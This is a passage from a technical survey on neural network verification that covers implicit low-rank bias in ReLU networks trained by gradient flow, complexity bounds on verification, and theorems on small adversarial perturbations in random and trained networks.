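*Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) showed that the conservation law for whole matrices fails for ReLU layers in general, but proved that part of it survives, assuming the weights have stopped changing sign. For each hidden neuron, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant. The matrix law also needs a similar law for every pair of neurons in a layer. The paper's proof of that law requires the two neurons to be active on the same training examples, which is always true of linear neurons but generally not of ReLUs.

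Le and Jegelka's alignment theorem covers ReLU networks that end in several linear layers. These final layers approach rank one and align if the data are linearly separable, the loss is logistic and starts below that of the zero network, and the limiting direction of the weights has no zero entries. But these layers were already easy for a verifier, which could multiply them together into one. The theorem also assumes a single output, and Le and Jegelka cite negative results for linear networks with several outputs.

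Experiments on practical networks show partial alignment at best. Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image classifier with ReLUs, on CIFAR-10 and measured the ratio of spectral norm to Frobenius norm in each of its last three layers. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix. It stayed below 1 but was far above the minimum possible for matrices of those shapes (about 0.03, 0.02 and 0.3). Yunis et al. found that the largest singular values grew fastest even though neighbouring layers were only weakly aligned. As the misaligned example shows, falling rank alone would not make either cheap bound exact.

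Theory has not yet closed this gap. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) shows that the dominant directions in a product of matrices align when their singular values are far enough apart. It uses this to describe training in networks with fixed on-off patterns, but it assumes the separation and the resulting alignment instead of deriving them from training. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) allows the patterns to change and proves an alignment result for shallow networks on data where the classes point in clearly different directions. The weights grow only in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so getting close to the limit again takes a long time. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes related results for two-layer ReLU networks and treats the extension to more layers as largely open.

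## Two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow

Gradient flow drives the layers of a deep linear network towards rank one, but linear networks are easy to verify whatever their rank. Low rank would be worth much more in a network with ReLUs, where a proof may have to treat exponentially many activation patterns. Most theorems about this case concern networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

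where the weight vectors $w_j$ form the rows of a matrix $W$. Whether training lowers the rank of $W$ depends on the data, the activation function and the size of the initial weights. When it does, exact verification becomes much easier, but the network may also be less robust.

### Two neurons and two examples

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, studied about the smallest network in which the question makes sense. It takes two-dimensional inputs, has two hidden neurons without biases and two outputs, and is trained on two examples with squared error. The first-layer weight matrix $W$ is 2×2, so low rank means rank one. A rank-one solution with zero error exists whenever the two training inputs point in different directions, because the neurons can have opposite weight vectors chosen so that each is on for exactly one example,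 and the output weights can then fit the targets.

Gradient flow does not find this solution for half of all random pairs of inputs. Suppose the inputs are unit vectors between 90° and 180° apart, the targets are linearly independent unit vectors, and the initial weights are small. Timor and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches zero error, $W$ has rank two. Intuitively, each update to a neuron's weight vector combines only the examples for which that neuron is on. If the two neurons come to fit different examples, their weight vectors end up roughly along those examples, which are not parallel.

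The rank is often not even close to one. If the inputs are 120° apart and the output weights start at zero, the probability is at least 2/9 that the two weight vectors end up between 60° and 150° apart, with lengths between 0.87 and 1.42. An experiment with inputs about 91° apart suggested that the true probability is high.

For sufficiently deep ReLU networks, by contrast, Timor and colleagues proved that the zero-error solutions with the smallest total squared weights have layers close to rank one on average. A similar result holds for classifiers with the largest possible margin. But both results concern optimal solutions, and no theorem guarantees that gradient flow reaches them.

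### Leaky ReLUs and nearly orthogonal data

A leaky ReLU outputs $z$ for positive $z$ and $\gamma z$ for negative $z$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For two-layer networks of this kind, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved that gradient flow does find low rank if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. For $m$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the condition is

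$$\min_i \|x_i\|^2 \;\ge\; 3\gamma^{-3} R^2\, m \max_{i \ne j} |x_i \cdot x_j|,$$

where $R$ is the length of the longest input divided by that of the shortest. Random Gaussian inputs satisfy it when their dimension is at least about the square of the number of examples.

The theorem also assumes that the hidden neurons have no biases, that the output weights stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, and that the average logistic loss falls below $(\ln 2)/m$ at some point. The weights then converge in direction to a network in which all neurons with a positive output weight share one weight vector and all the others share another. So $W$ has rank at most two, and the $n$ neurons do the work of two:

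$$f(x) = \phi(p \cdot x) - \phi(q \cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the leaky ReLU and $p$ and $q$ are multiples of the shared vectors. Because $\phi$ is strictly increasing, $f(x)$ is positive exactly when $p \cdot x > q \cdot x$. The boundary between the classes is therefore flat, and the distance from any input to it is $|(p-q)\cdot x| / \|p-q\|$. That formula is an exact robustness certificate, and a checker can evaluate it in one pass over the weights.

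Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, obtained similar results for ordinary gradient descent on nearly orthogonal data. They grouped neurons by the sign of their output weights and measured the stable rank of each group's weight matrix. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and it equals 1 only for a matrix of rank one. With leaky ReLUs, each group's stable rank tends to 1, but its difference from 1 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With ordinary ReLUs, each group's stable rank stays below a constant, which is about 2 when the inputs are exactly orthogonal.

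Real datasets usually have too many examples to be nearly orthogonal. Frei and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10. With standard initial weights, the stable rank never fell below 74, but with smaller initial weights, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit.

Later theorems support the role of small initial weights. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) analyses gradient flow on general datasets with a slightly smoothed ReLU. Early in training, the neurons that grow fastest cluster around directions that depend on the data but not on the width of the network, while the rest stay much smaller. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) shows that more data can reduce the number of such directions.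 In one regression problem with $d$ inputs and more than about $d^3 \log d$ examples, the trained network ends up close to the ordinary least squares solution, a linear function, and never fits the noise in the training data. By contrast, neurons could settle in on the order of $2^m$ directions when there are $m$ exactly orthogonal examples.

### What exact low rank does for a proof

Suppose that $W$ has rank exactly $r$. It then factors as $W = UV$, where $V$ has only $r$ rows, and every hidden neuron depends on the input only through the $r$ numbers $y = Vx$. Each ReLU switches on or off along a hyperplane in the $r$-dimensional space of $y$. The number of activation patterns is at most the number of regions into which $n$ hyperplanes can cut this space:

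$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{r}.$$

For fixed $r$, this grows like $n^r$. With $n = 100$ and $r = 2$, it is $1 + 100 + 4950 = 5051$, compared with $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ conceivable patterns. If there are no biases, all the lines pass through the origin and there are at most 200 patterns.

For each pattern, a proof needs one linear program to bound the output over the part of the input box that produces that pattern. The checker multiplies $U$ and $V$ to confirm the rank, lists the regions itself, and verifies 5,051 sets of multipliers. A computer can do this easily even if the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

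This method relies only on the rank of the weights, so encoding a logic formula in them cannot make a network hard if its first layer has low rank. Soltanalian's networks can still be hard because they give each variable its own input, which makes the rank as large as the number of variables.

Whether low rank keeps the number of activation patterns small depends on the first layer. If the first layer has rank 2 and a second hidden layer of 100 ReLUs follows, each of the 5,051 regions splits into at most 5,051 smaller ones, for a total of at most about 25.5 million. If only the second hidden layer has low rank, the first can still produce exponentially many patterns.

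The limit on the number of patterns rises steeply with the rank $r$. For 100 neurons, it is 166,751 at rank 3, about 79 million at rank 5 and about 19 trillion at rank 10.

### Why the exponent is hard to reduce

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a two-layer network with $d$ inputs ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard with $d$ as the parameter. An algorithm with running time $f(d)$ times a fixed polynomial, for any function $f$, would therefore give a comparable algorithm for finding $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph, which few complexity theorists expect to exist. This is strong evidence against an algorithm with a running time like $2^r n^3$ for $n$ neurons and rank $r$, which would need only about a billion steps for 100 neurons and rank 10.

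The proof starts from the problem of finding $k$ mutually connected nodes, one of each colour, in a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours. Froese and colleagues encode this problem in a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to $k$. Ordinary hardness proofs can use networks with any number of inputs, so they don't establish hardness for networks with few inputs.

The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption, states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for the problem needs time $n^{\Omega(d)}$, so listing all the regions is essentially optimal. A matrix with $d$ columns has rank at most $d$, so the same limits apply when the parameter is the rank. They also apply to approximating the maximum output within any constant factor and to computing the Lipschitz constant exactly.

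For deep networks, even a rank-one first layer is not enough. The hard narrow networks of Bournez and colleagues have a single input, so their first layer has rank one.

The limits for two-layer networks apply only to running time, so low-rank networks might still have certificates much shorter than $n^r$. Trained networks might also have further structure that an algorithm could use.

### When the rank is only approximately low

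Gradient flow reaches exact low rank only in the limit, so a proof about an actual network has to deal with what is left over. Write $W = W_r + E$, where $W_r$ keeps the $r$ largest singular values and $E$ contains the rest. The spectral norm of $E$ is $\sigma_{r+1}$, the largest discarded singular value. Suppose the property concerns inputs within distance $\rho$ of some point $x_0$. We can replace $W$ by $W_r$ and add the constant vector $E x_0$ to the biases, which does not affect the rank. The inputs to the ReLUs then change by $E(x - x_0)$, whose length is at most $\sigma_{r+1}\rho$. ReLUs cannot enlarge a difference, so the simplified network $f_r$ satisfies

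$$|f(x) - f_r(x)| \;\le\; \|a\|\, \sigma_{r+1}\, \rho,$$

where $a$ is the vector of output weights. If $f_r$ has the property with a margin larger than the right-hand side, $f$ has it too. In effect, this applies the norm-product bound to the leftover part alone and treats the main part exactly.

For example, a network with 100 neurons and output weights of $\pm 0.1$ has $\|a\| = 1$. If its inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels and each pixel may change by up to 0.1, then $\rho = 2.8$. If the third singular value is 0.01, the error is at most 0.028, and the 5,051 linear programs prove any property that holds with a slightly larger margin. If the third singular value is 0.5, the error bound is 1.4, which may well exceed the margin.

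Low stable rank does not guarantee a small leftover. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.01 has a stable rank of about 1.01 but a true rank of 100. A stable rank of $s$ guarantees only that $\sigma_{r+1} \le \sigma_1 \sqrt{(s-1)/r}$. Frei and colleagues measured a stable rank of 3.25, for which we would have to keep 225 singular values to guarantee that the largest discarded one is at most a tenth of $\sigma_1$. With 512 neurons and rank 225, the limit on the number of patterns is above $10^{150}$. The actual singular values may fall much faster than this, but a prover would have to compute them to show it.

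As in deep linear networks, part of the leftover comes from the random initialization. Kou and colleagues write each weight vector as its initial value plus a combination of training inputs, because gradient descent only adds multiples of those inputs. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the part of the initial weights outside the span of the examples never changes.

Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, shrinks it here too. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derived a bound on rank from the same effect. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for a single example is a matrix of rank one. Each step of stochastic gradient descent multiplies the old weights by $1 - 2\mu\lambda$, where $\mu$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, and then adds the gradients of a batch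 of $B$ examples. Old contributions fade, so the weights consist almost entirely of recent gradients. If the norm of the layer settles down, then after enough steps the layer, divided by its norm, lies within $\varepsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

$$\frac{B \ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

This bound holds for any data, width and depth, but it is usually too large to help a verifier. In one of their experiments, with batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008, the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 19,900, which is more than the full rank of most weight matrices. The measured ranks did fall with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, as predicted.

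*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that stronger weight decay gives lower rank. Models with very strong decay still generalized at much lower rank, but past some point all the weights collapsed towards zero. An engineer who wants a network that is easy to verify could therefore increase weight decay, but only up to that point.

### Small weights and nearby adversarial examples

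Even if training produced simple weights, the property an engineer wants to prove might be false. Several theorems show that the bias toward small weights can itself make a trained network non-robust.

They build on a result by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about ReLU networks whose output scales with a power of their weights. Once gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss has brought the loss low enough, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

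$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all weights and biases and $y_i = \pm 1$ is the label. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, but need not be one. For a linear classifier, small weights under these constraints mean a large distance between the boundary and the data. One might expect the same for ReLU networks.

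Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved the opposite for two-layer networks on nearly orthogonal data. The $m$ inputs have length $\sqrt d$, each class contains at least a fixed fraction of them, and

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j| + 1)}.$$

Some network with one neuron per example then classifies every example correctly, and only perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ change its output label, which is the best possible. But at every stationary point, for any width and any initial weights, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to change the label. If the inner products between examples stay bounded and $m$ is proportional to $d$, the size of this perturbation does not grow with $d$. The same vector, up to sign, works for every example. It points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so an attacker can compute its direction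 from the data without seeing the network.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ orthogonal examples, $x_i = \sqrt d\, e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The first half are positive and the rest negative. Take $d = 10{,}000$, so that each input has length 100, and compare two networks with one neuron per example and output weights $y_j$:

- Network A has weight vectors $0.02\,e_j$ and biases of −1.
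- Network B has weight vectors $0.01\,e_j$ and no biases.

Both networks output exactly $y_i$ on every example, and the total squared weights of B are about half those of A. In A, every neuron except the one for $x_i$ receives an input of −1 and is off. In B, those neurons receive exactly 0, so any increase switches them on. Raising each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples by 0.04 is a perturbation of length 2.83. In B, it switches on 5,000 negative neurons, which subtract 0.0004 each and 2 in total, changing the output on a positive example from 1 to −1. A still classifies every example correctly under any perturbation shorter than 50.

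The general proof follows the same pattern. The KKT conditions make every weight vector a combination of training inputs with known signs. Moving from a positive example along $-\sum_i y_i x_i$ therefore raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive neuron. The conditions also ensure that the negative neurons don't start far below their thresholds, so a short step activates them, and their small contributions then add up.

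The theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions, but Vardi and colleagues observed the same effect in experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly affected the size of the perturbation.

For the fragile network B, the norm-product bound is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, which certifies robustness up to a distance of 1, and the true limit is about 1.41. For the robust network A, the bound is 2, which certifies robustness only up to a distance of 0.5, a hundredth of the true limit of 50. An easily computed bound on small weights can therefore be much looser for a robust network than for a fragile one.

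Network A still has a short certificate of a different kind. If the input moves less than 50 from $x_i$, the input to each neuron changes by less than $0.02 \times 50 = 1$. The neuron for $x_i$ stays on and all the others stay off, so no ReLU is unstable. The proof takes one line per neuron and does not depend on low rank, since the first layer of A has rank 10,000.

### Clustered data and a limit on low-rank networks

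Robustness on new examples matters more than robustness on training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples from $k$ clusters. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, and each point is a centre plus Gaussian noise. For example, the data could have about $\sqrt d$ clusters with random centres and noise of standard deviation 1. The training set needs at least $k \ln^2 d$ examples, which is enough to include every cluster.

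With high probability, every stationary point then classifies nearly all new examples correctly, at any width, so the preference for small weights prevents harmful overfitting. But if each class has a fixed fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the network's answer on nearly all new examples. Another network, with one neuron per cluster, gives the same answers under perturbations up to $\sqrt d/8$.

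A linear classifier gives the intuition. If its weight vector is $1/d$ times the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label of ±1, then its output has absolute value close to 1 on every cluster. The weight vector has length about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so an input can reach the boundary by moving about $\sqrt{d/k}$ parallel to it. This distance shrinks as the number of clusters $k$ grows, because the classifier combines them all in one direction.

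Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that a network trained from small initial weights on $K$ orthogonal clusters, with centres of length 1 and little noise, approaches one with only two distinct weight directions. These would be the average of the positive centres and the average of the negative ones. They proved that this two-direction network generalizes well but is robust only to perturbations smaller than about $1/\sqrt K$. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for exactly orthogonal centres, fixed output weights, and gradient descent run for a finite time. In this setting, each hidden neuron comes close to a nearly equally weighted average of cluster centres.

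The first layer of Min and Vidal's two-direction network has rank two. Merging the duplicate neurons leaves only two ReLUs, so a verifier can construct a proof with at most four cases. But for 100 clusters, the proof certifies robustness only up to a distance of about 0.1.

Low rank makes some loss of robustness unavoidable on such data, whatever the training method. Suppose that $W$ has rank $r$, that the $K$ centres divide evenly between the classes, and that the network classifies them all correctly. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that the first layer can detect. Moving from a centre $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i + P(\mu_j - \mu_i)$ gives the same output as $\mu_j$. The squared lengths of all the projected centres add up to at most $r$, because the centres are orthogonal unit vectors. Each class therefore contains a centre whose projection is short, and choosing these two as $\mu_i$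 and $\mu_j$ gives an adversarial perturbation of length at most

$$2\sqrt{r/K}.$$

For $K = 100$ and rank 2, this is 0.28. A network that is robust at a distance of 0.7 around every centre needs rank 13 or more, and with 100 neurons the upper bound on the number of patterns is then above $10^{15}$. On this data, counting patterns gives a short proof only for networks that are not very robust, so a short proof for a robust network has to use something else, such as ReLUs that stay off.

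### When training does give robust networks

The results above depend on the data, and on some datasets the same bias helps. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies leaky ReLU networks on linearly separable, symmetric data, where for every example $x$ the training set also contains $-x$ with the opposite label. From small initial weights, gradient flow converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin. Its boundary is as far from the training data as a flat boundary can be, and the certificate is again a single formula.

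This outcome is fragile. For any linearly separable dataset, Lyu and colleagues show how to add three examples that make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier with a suboptimal margin. A flat boundary may also be a poor choice. On the 10,000 orthogonal examples above, every flat boundary comes within distance 1 of some example, whereas network A is robust up to distance 50. Frei and colleagues' theorem applies to these examples, so a leaky ReLU network trained on them would end up with a flat boundary and be robust up to distance 1 at most.

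Min and Vidal propose a different activation function. They raise the output of each ReLU to a power $p$ and divide by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$, which weakens neurons at a wide angle to the input. They conjecture that if $p$ is at least 3 but not too large, gradient flow from small initial weights learns each cluster centre separately. They prove that a network that has learned the centres this way is robust up to a distance of about 0.71 for any number of clusters, provided the noise is small enough. They support the conjecture about training with a partial analysis and experiments. The new activation is not piecewise linear, so the linear programs above don't apply directly.

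Li and colleagues kept the ReLU but trained the network to predict the cluster instead of one of two classes, then derived the class from the predicted cluster. In their setting, gradient descent provably learns the individual centres, and the resulting classifier is robust at distances of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible. They also report better robustness from finer labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first layer must represent all $k$ centres, so its rank is no longer small. The guarantee holds with high probability over the training data and the initial weights, and it does not by itself give a checker a proof about a particular trained network.

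## Networks with random weights and their adversarial examples

Training usually starts from random weights, and the trained weights keep traces of them. A very wide network can fit its training data while its weights hardly change, so theorems about random networks sometimes carry over to trained ones. Random networks also compute simple functions even though their weights have no structure, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found for networks with seven input bits. Later theorems confirm a version of this for wide networks, but other theorems show that random networks have adversarial examples very close to almost every input.

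### How many bits change the answer

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied ReLU networks that sort strings of $d$ bits, each 1 or −1, into two classes. The weights and biases are independent Gaussian numbers, and the sign of the output gives the class. They asked how many bits of a given string have to flip to change its class.

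Someone who chooses the best bits needs, for large $d$, an average of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\pi \ln d}}$$

flips. If random bits flip one after another, the average number grows in proportion to $d$, and simulations put it at about $d/3$. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions, the two averages are one and two. With 784 bits, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a random network takes about 4.3 chosen flips or 260 random ones.

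The proof treats the layers as infinitely wide, which makes the outputs on any two strings jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that depends only on how many bits the strings share. For networks without biases, a rough calculation similar to one in the paper explains both numbers. In units of the output's typical size, flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount of about $2/\sqrt d$. The effects of random flips partly cancel, so $h$ of them change the output by about $2\sqrt{h/d}$, which reaches 1 at $h = d/4$. An adversary can instead choose the flips that change the output most in one direction. The largest $\sqrt d$ or so of $d$ Gaussian numbers are about $\sqrt{\ln d}$ times the typical size, so $h$ chosen flips change the output by about $2h\sqrt{\ln d/d}$. Setting this equal to the average absolute output, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, gives the formula above.

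These results are evidence that random networks compute simple functions, in the sense of low sensitivity to changes in the input. They are weaker evidence that these functions have short descriptions. Parity has a very short description, but flipping any bit changes its value, so random networks almost never compute it. De Palma and colleagues also state that every function with low sensitivity has low Kolmogorov complexity, but this is true only relative to the $2^d$ bits that a typical function needs. For example, a function could output 1 only in small balls around exponentially many arbitrarily chosen strings that are far apart. Most inputs would be many flips away from a change of class, but no short program could compute the function.

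With tanh activations, the number of chosen flips grows with $d$ in the same way, but the constant factor can be exponentially small in the number of layers. This fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that tanh networks can lose much of their simplicity bias.

De Palma and colleagues also trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones in black-and-white MNIST images. Changing a trained network's answer still took about 4.3 bit flips from random strings, compared with about 10.5 from correctly classified test images and 2.3 from misclassified ones. They counted flips with a greedy search that flips the most effective bit at each step. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the true distance, and it does not prove that fewer flips would leave the answer unchanged.

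### The first theorem about fragile random networks

A function can be insensitive to most changes to its input and still be fragile. One example is the linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a random unit vector and $x$ has length $\sqrt d$. When the dimension $d$ is large, $w$ is almost perpendicular to $x$, so $f(x)$ is typically about 1 in size, far below its largest possible value of $\sqrt d$. Moving $x$ a distance of about 1 along $w$ is enough to change the sign of $f(x)$.

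Earlier explanations of adversarial examples often relied on how the inputs are distributed. For instance, if the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier that gives both answers reasonably often will have adversarial examples near most inputs. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, traced adversarial examples to the network instead. Their theorem holds for any fixed nonzero input, so it also applies to tasks that another classifier, such as a person, could solve robustly.

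The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With probability tending to 1 as $d$ grows, gradient flow on the input changes the sign of the output within a distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. Daniely and Schacham knew of no earlier result that bounded the Euclidean distance to an adversarial example for such a large class of networks, or that guaranteed that a gradient method would find one. Shamir and co-workers had bounded the number of coordinates that need to change, but not the size of each change.

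The proof relies on the layers shrinking in width. An inactive ReLU in effect deletes a column from the next weight matrix. A random matrix with far fewer rows than columns can lose most of its columns and still map the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of constant radius. The norm of the gradient therefore stays above some constant throughout a neighbourhood of $x$, and following the gradient far enough must change the sign of the network's output.

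### One gradient step in 3,072 dimensions

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to two-layer networks with more neurons than inputs, and showed that one step is enough. Their network is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x).$$

Each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the entries of each $w_j$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and $x$ has length $\sqrt d$.

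We first need the size of the output. Each $w_j \cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian number, so the square of its ReLU averages 1/2. The signs $a_j$ are independent, so the cross terms in $f(x)^2$ average to zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(x)^2 = \frac1k \cdot k \cdot \frac12 = \frac12.$$

The output is therefore typically about 0.7 in size, whatever the values of $d$ and $k$.

The gradient adds up the weight vectors of the neurons that are on:

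$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j:\,w_j\cdot x > 0} a_j w_j.$$

About half of the neurons are on, and each $w_j$ has length close to 1. Because the signs are random, the squared lengths again add up, so the gradient's squared length is about 1/2 and its length is about 0.7.

If the gradient stayed the same along the step, moving the input a distance of $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ along the gradient, in the direction that brings the output toward zero, would make the output zero, and a slightly longer step would change its sign. This distance is about 1 and the input has length $\sqrt d$, so the relative size of the perturbation is about $1/\sqrt d$.

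A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3{,}072$. If the image is scaled so that a typical entry has size 1, its length is 55.4. The ratio $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, which averages 0.8 and is below 2 about 95% of the time. A step of length 2, or 3.6% of the image's length, therefore changes the answer of about 95% of such networks.

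For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that the direction $\sum_j a_j w_j$ works as well as the gradient. This direction does not depend on the input, so an attacker can use the same perturbation, up to sign, on many images.

### Why near-linearity is hard to prove

The calculation above assumed a constant gradient. Bubeck and colleagues bound the resulting error by the length of the step times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of $x$, so they must show that this change is much smaller than the gradient itself.

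This is plausible for a direction fixed in advance. With $d = 3{,}072$, a step of length 1 perpendicular to $x$ turns the input by about 0.018 radians, which switches a given ReLU with probability $0.018/\pi$, or about 0.6%. The switched neurons have random signs, so together they change the gradient by about $\sqrt{0.006} \approx 0.08$, while the gradient has length 0.7.

But the attacker moves along the gradient, which depends on the same random weights as the switches, so this argument from independence fails. Bubeck and colleagues instead prove that the gradient changes little for all displacements in a ball simultaneously. They cover the ball with a fine grid and show that a large change at any given grid point is so unlikely that, even with exponentially many points, there is probably no large change at any of them.

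They then have to handle the points between the grid points. With a smooth activation function, the gradient hardly changes over such short distances. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump over any distance, because it changes abruptly whenever a neuron switches on or off, so they bound the number of switches. At most $4d$ neurons can switch between a grid point and the points near it, and these switches change the gradient by at most about $\sqrt{d/k}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is small only if the network has many more neurons than inputs.

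For this reason, the ReLU theorem requires $k$ to be at least of order $d\,(\ln d)^2$. It also requires $k$ to stay below about $e^{d^{0.24}}$, because the grid has to become finer as the number of neurons grows. With smooth activations, the width only has to be large enough and less than exponential in $d$.

At the size of real images, the conditions for ReLU networks may be impossible to meet. If we set the unspecified constants to 1, the lower limit on $k$ for $d = 3{,}072$ is about 200,000 and the upper limit is about 1,000. The evidence at realistic sizes therefore comes from experiments. Bubeck and colleagues tested random inputs on random networks. With one hidden layer and both $d$ and $k$ above 50, moving along the gradient changed the sign of the output in every case. The average step needed stayed about the same as $d$ and $k$ grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved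 similarly, though the deeper ones seemed to need larger $d$ and $k$ before every attack succeeded.

### Deeper and wider networks

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved the result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. Widths can vary from layer to layer, as long as the smallest exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the largest. One gradient step with relative size of order $1/\sqrt d$ is again enough, although the constant can grow exponentially with depth.

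The proof writes the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer, each involving only that layer's switches. For each term, the narrowest layer before that term's layer determines how many grid points the proof needs. Everything after this narrow layer depends only on its outputs, so the grid can cover the space of those outputs instead of the larger space of inputs.

The theorem requires widths even further from practical sizes than the theorem for two layers does. With a single hidden layer, the proof assumes that the smallest width is at least the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest. If all widths are equal and the other constants are 1, the width must be a number with more than 700 digits.

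Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the depth cannot grow without limit. If there are at least $d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same width, and this width lies in a suitable range, then with probability at least 0.9 the output has the same sign on every nonzero input. The reason is that wide random ReLU layers make different inputs more alike. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, the cosine of the angle between them after one layer is about

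$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta.$$

After one layer, opposite inputs become perpendicular, and perpendicular inputs are 71° apart. After two layers, inputs that started perpendicular are 60° apart. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives every input the same answer.

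The remaining restriction, an upper limit on width, excluded the infinitely wide networks that De Palma and colleagues had analysed. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this limit for two-layer and deeper networks, and allowed almost any activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. In their main two-layer theorem, the probability of changing the sign tends to 1 even if the length of the step grows arbitrarily slowly with $d$, so the relative size of the perturbation can be barely above $1/\sqrt d$.

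Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient, so they don't need a grid. At the input $x$, the on-off pattern of the first layer depends on its weight matrix $W$ only through the product $Wx$. The part of $W$ that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$ is independent of $Wx$, so they can treat it as freshly drawn. They can then calculate the joint distribution of the outputs before and after a step along the gradient, even though the direction of the step depends on the weights.

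Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random networks of this kind also have adversarial examples, at a relative distance of about one over the square root of the number of values at each position. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced this distance to about one over the square root of the total number of inputs, for inputs whose entries are mostly of similar size, and showed that one gradient step finds the example. Their theorem requires a fixed depth, a limit on how the widths change between layers, and a smooth activation function. They conjecture that it also holds for ReLU.

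### Random changes and chosen changes

Random networks therefore tolerate hundreds of random bit flips but fail when an attacker changes every entry by a few percent. To compare these changes, we can convert them all to distances. A flip from 1 to −1 moves the input by 2, so $h$ flips move it by $2\sqrt h$. For ReLU networks without biases and with 3,072 inputs, the averages are as follows:

| Kind of change | Amount needed | Distance moved |
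|---|---|---|
| Random bit flips | about 1,000 flips | 64 |
| Best-chosen bit flips | about 8 flips | 5.6 |
| Step along the gradient | about 0.014 per entry | 0.8 |

The input itself has length 55.4, so random flips have to move it further than its own length.

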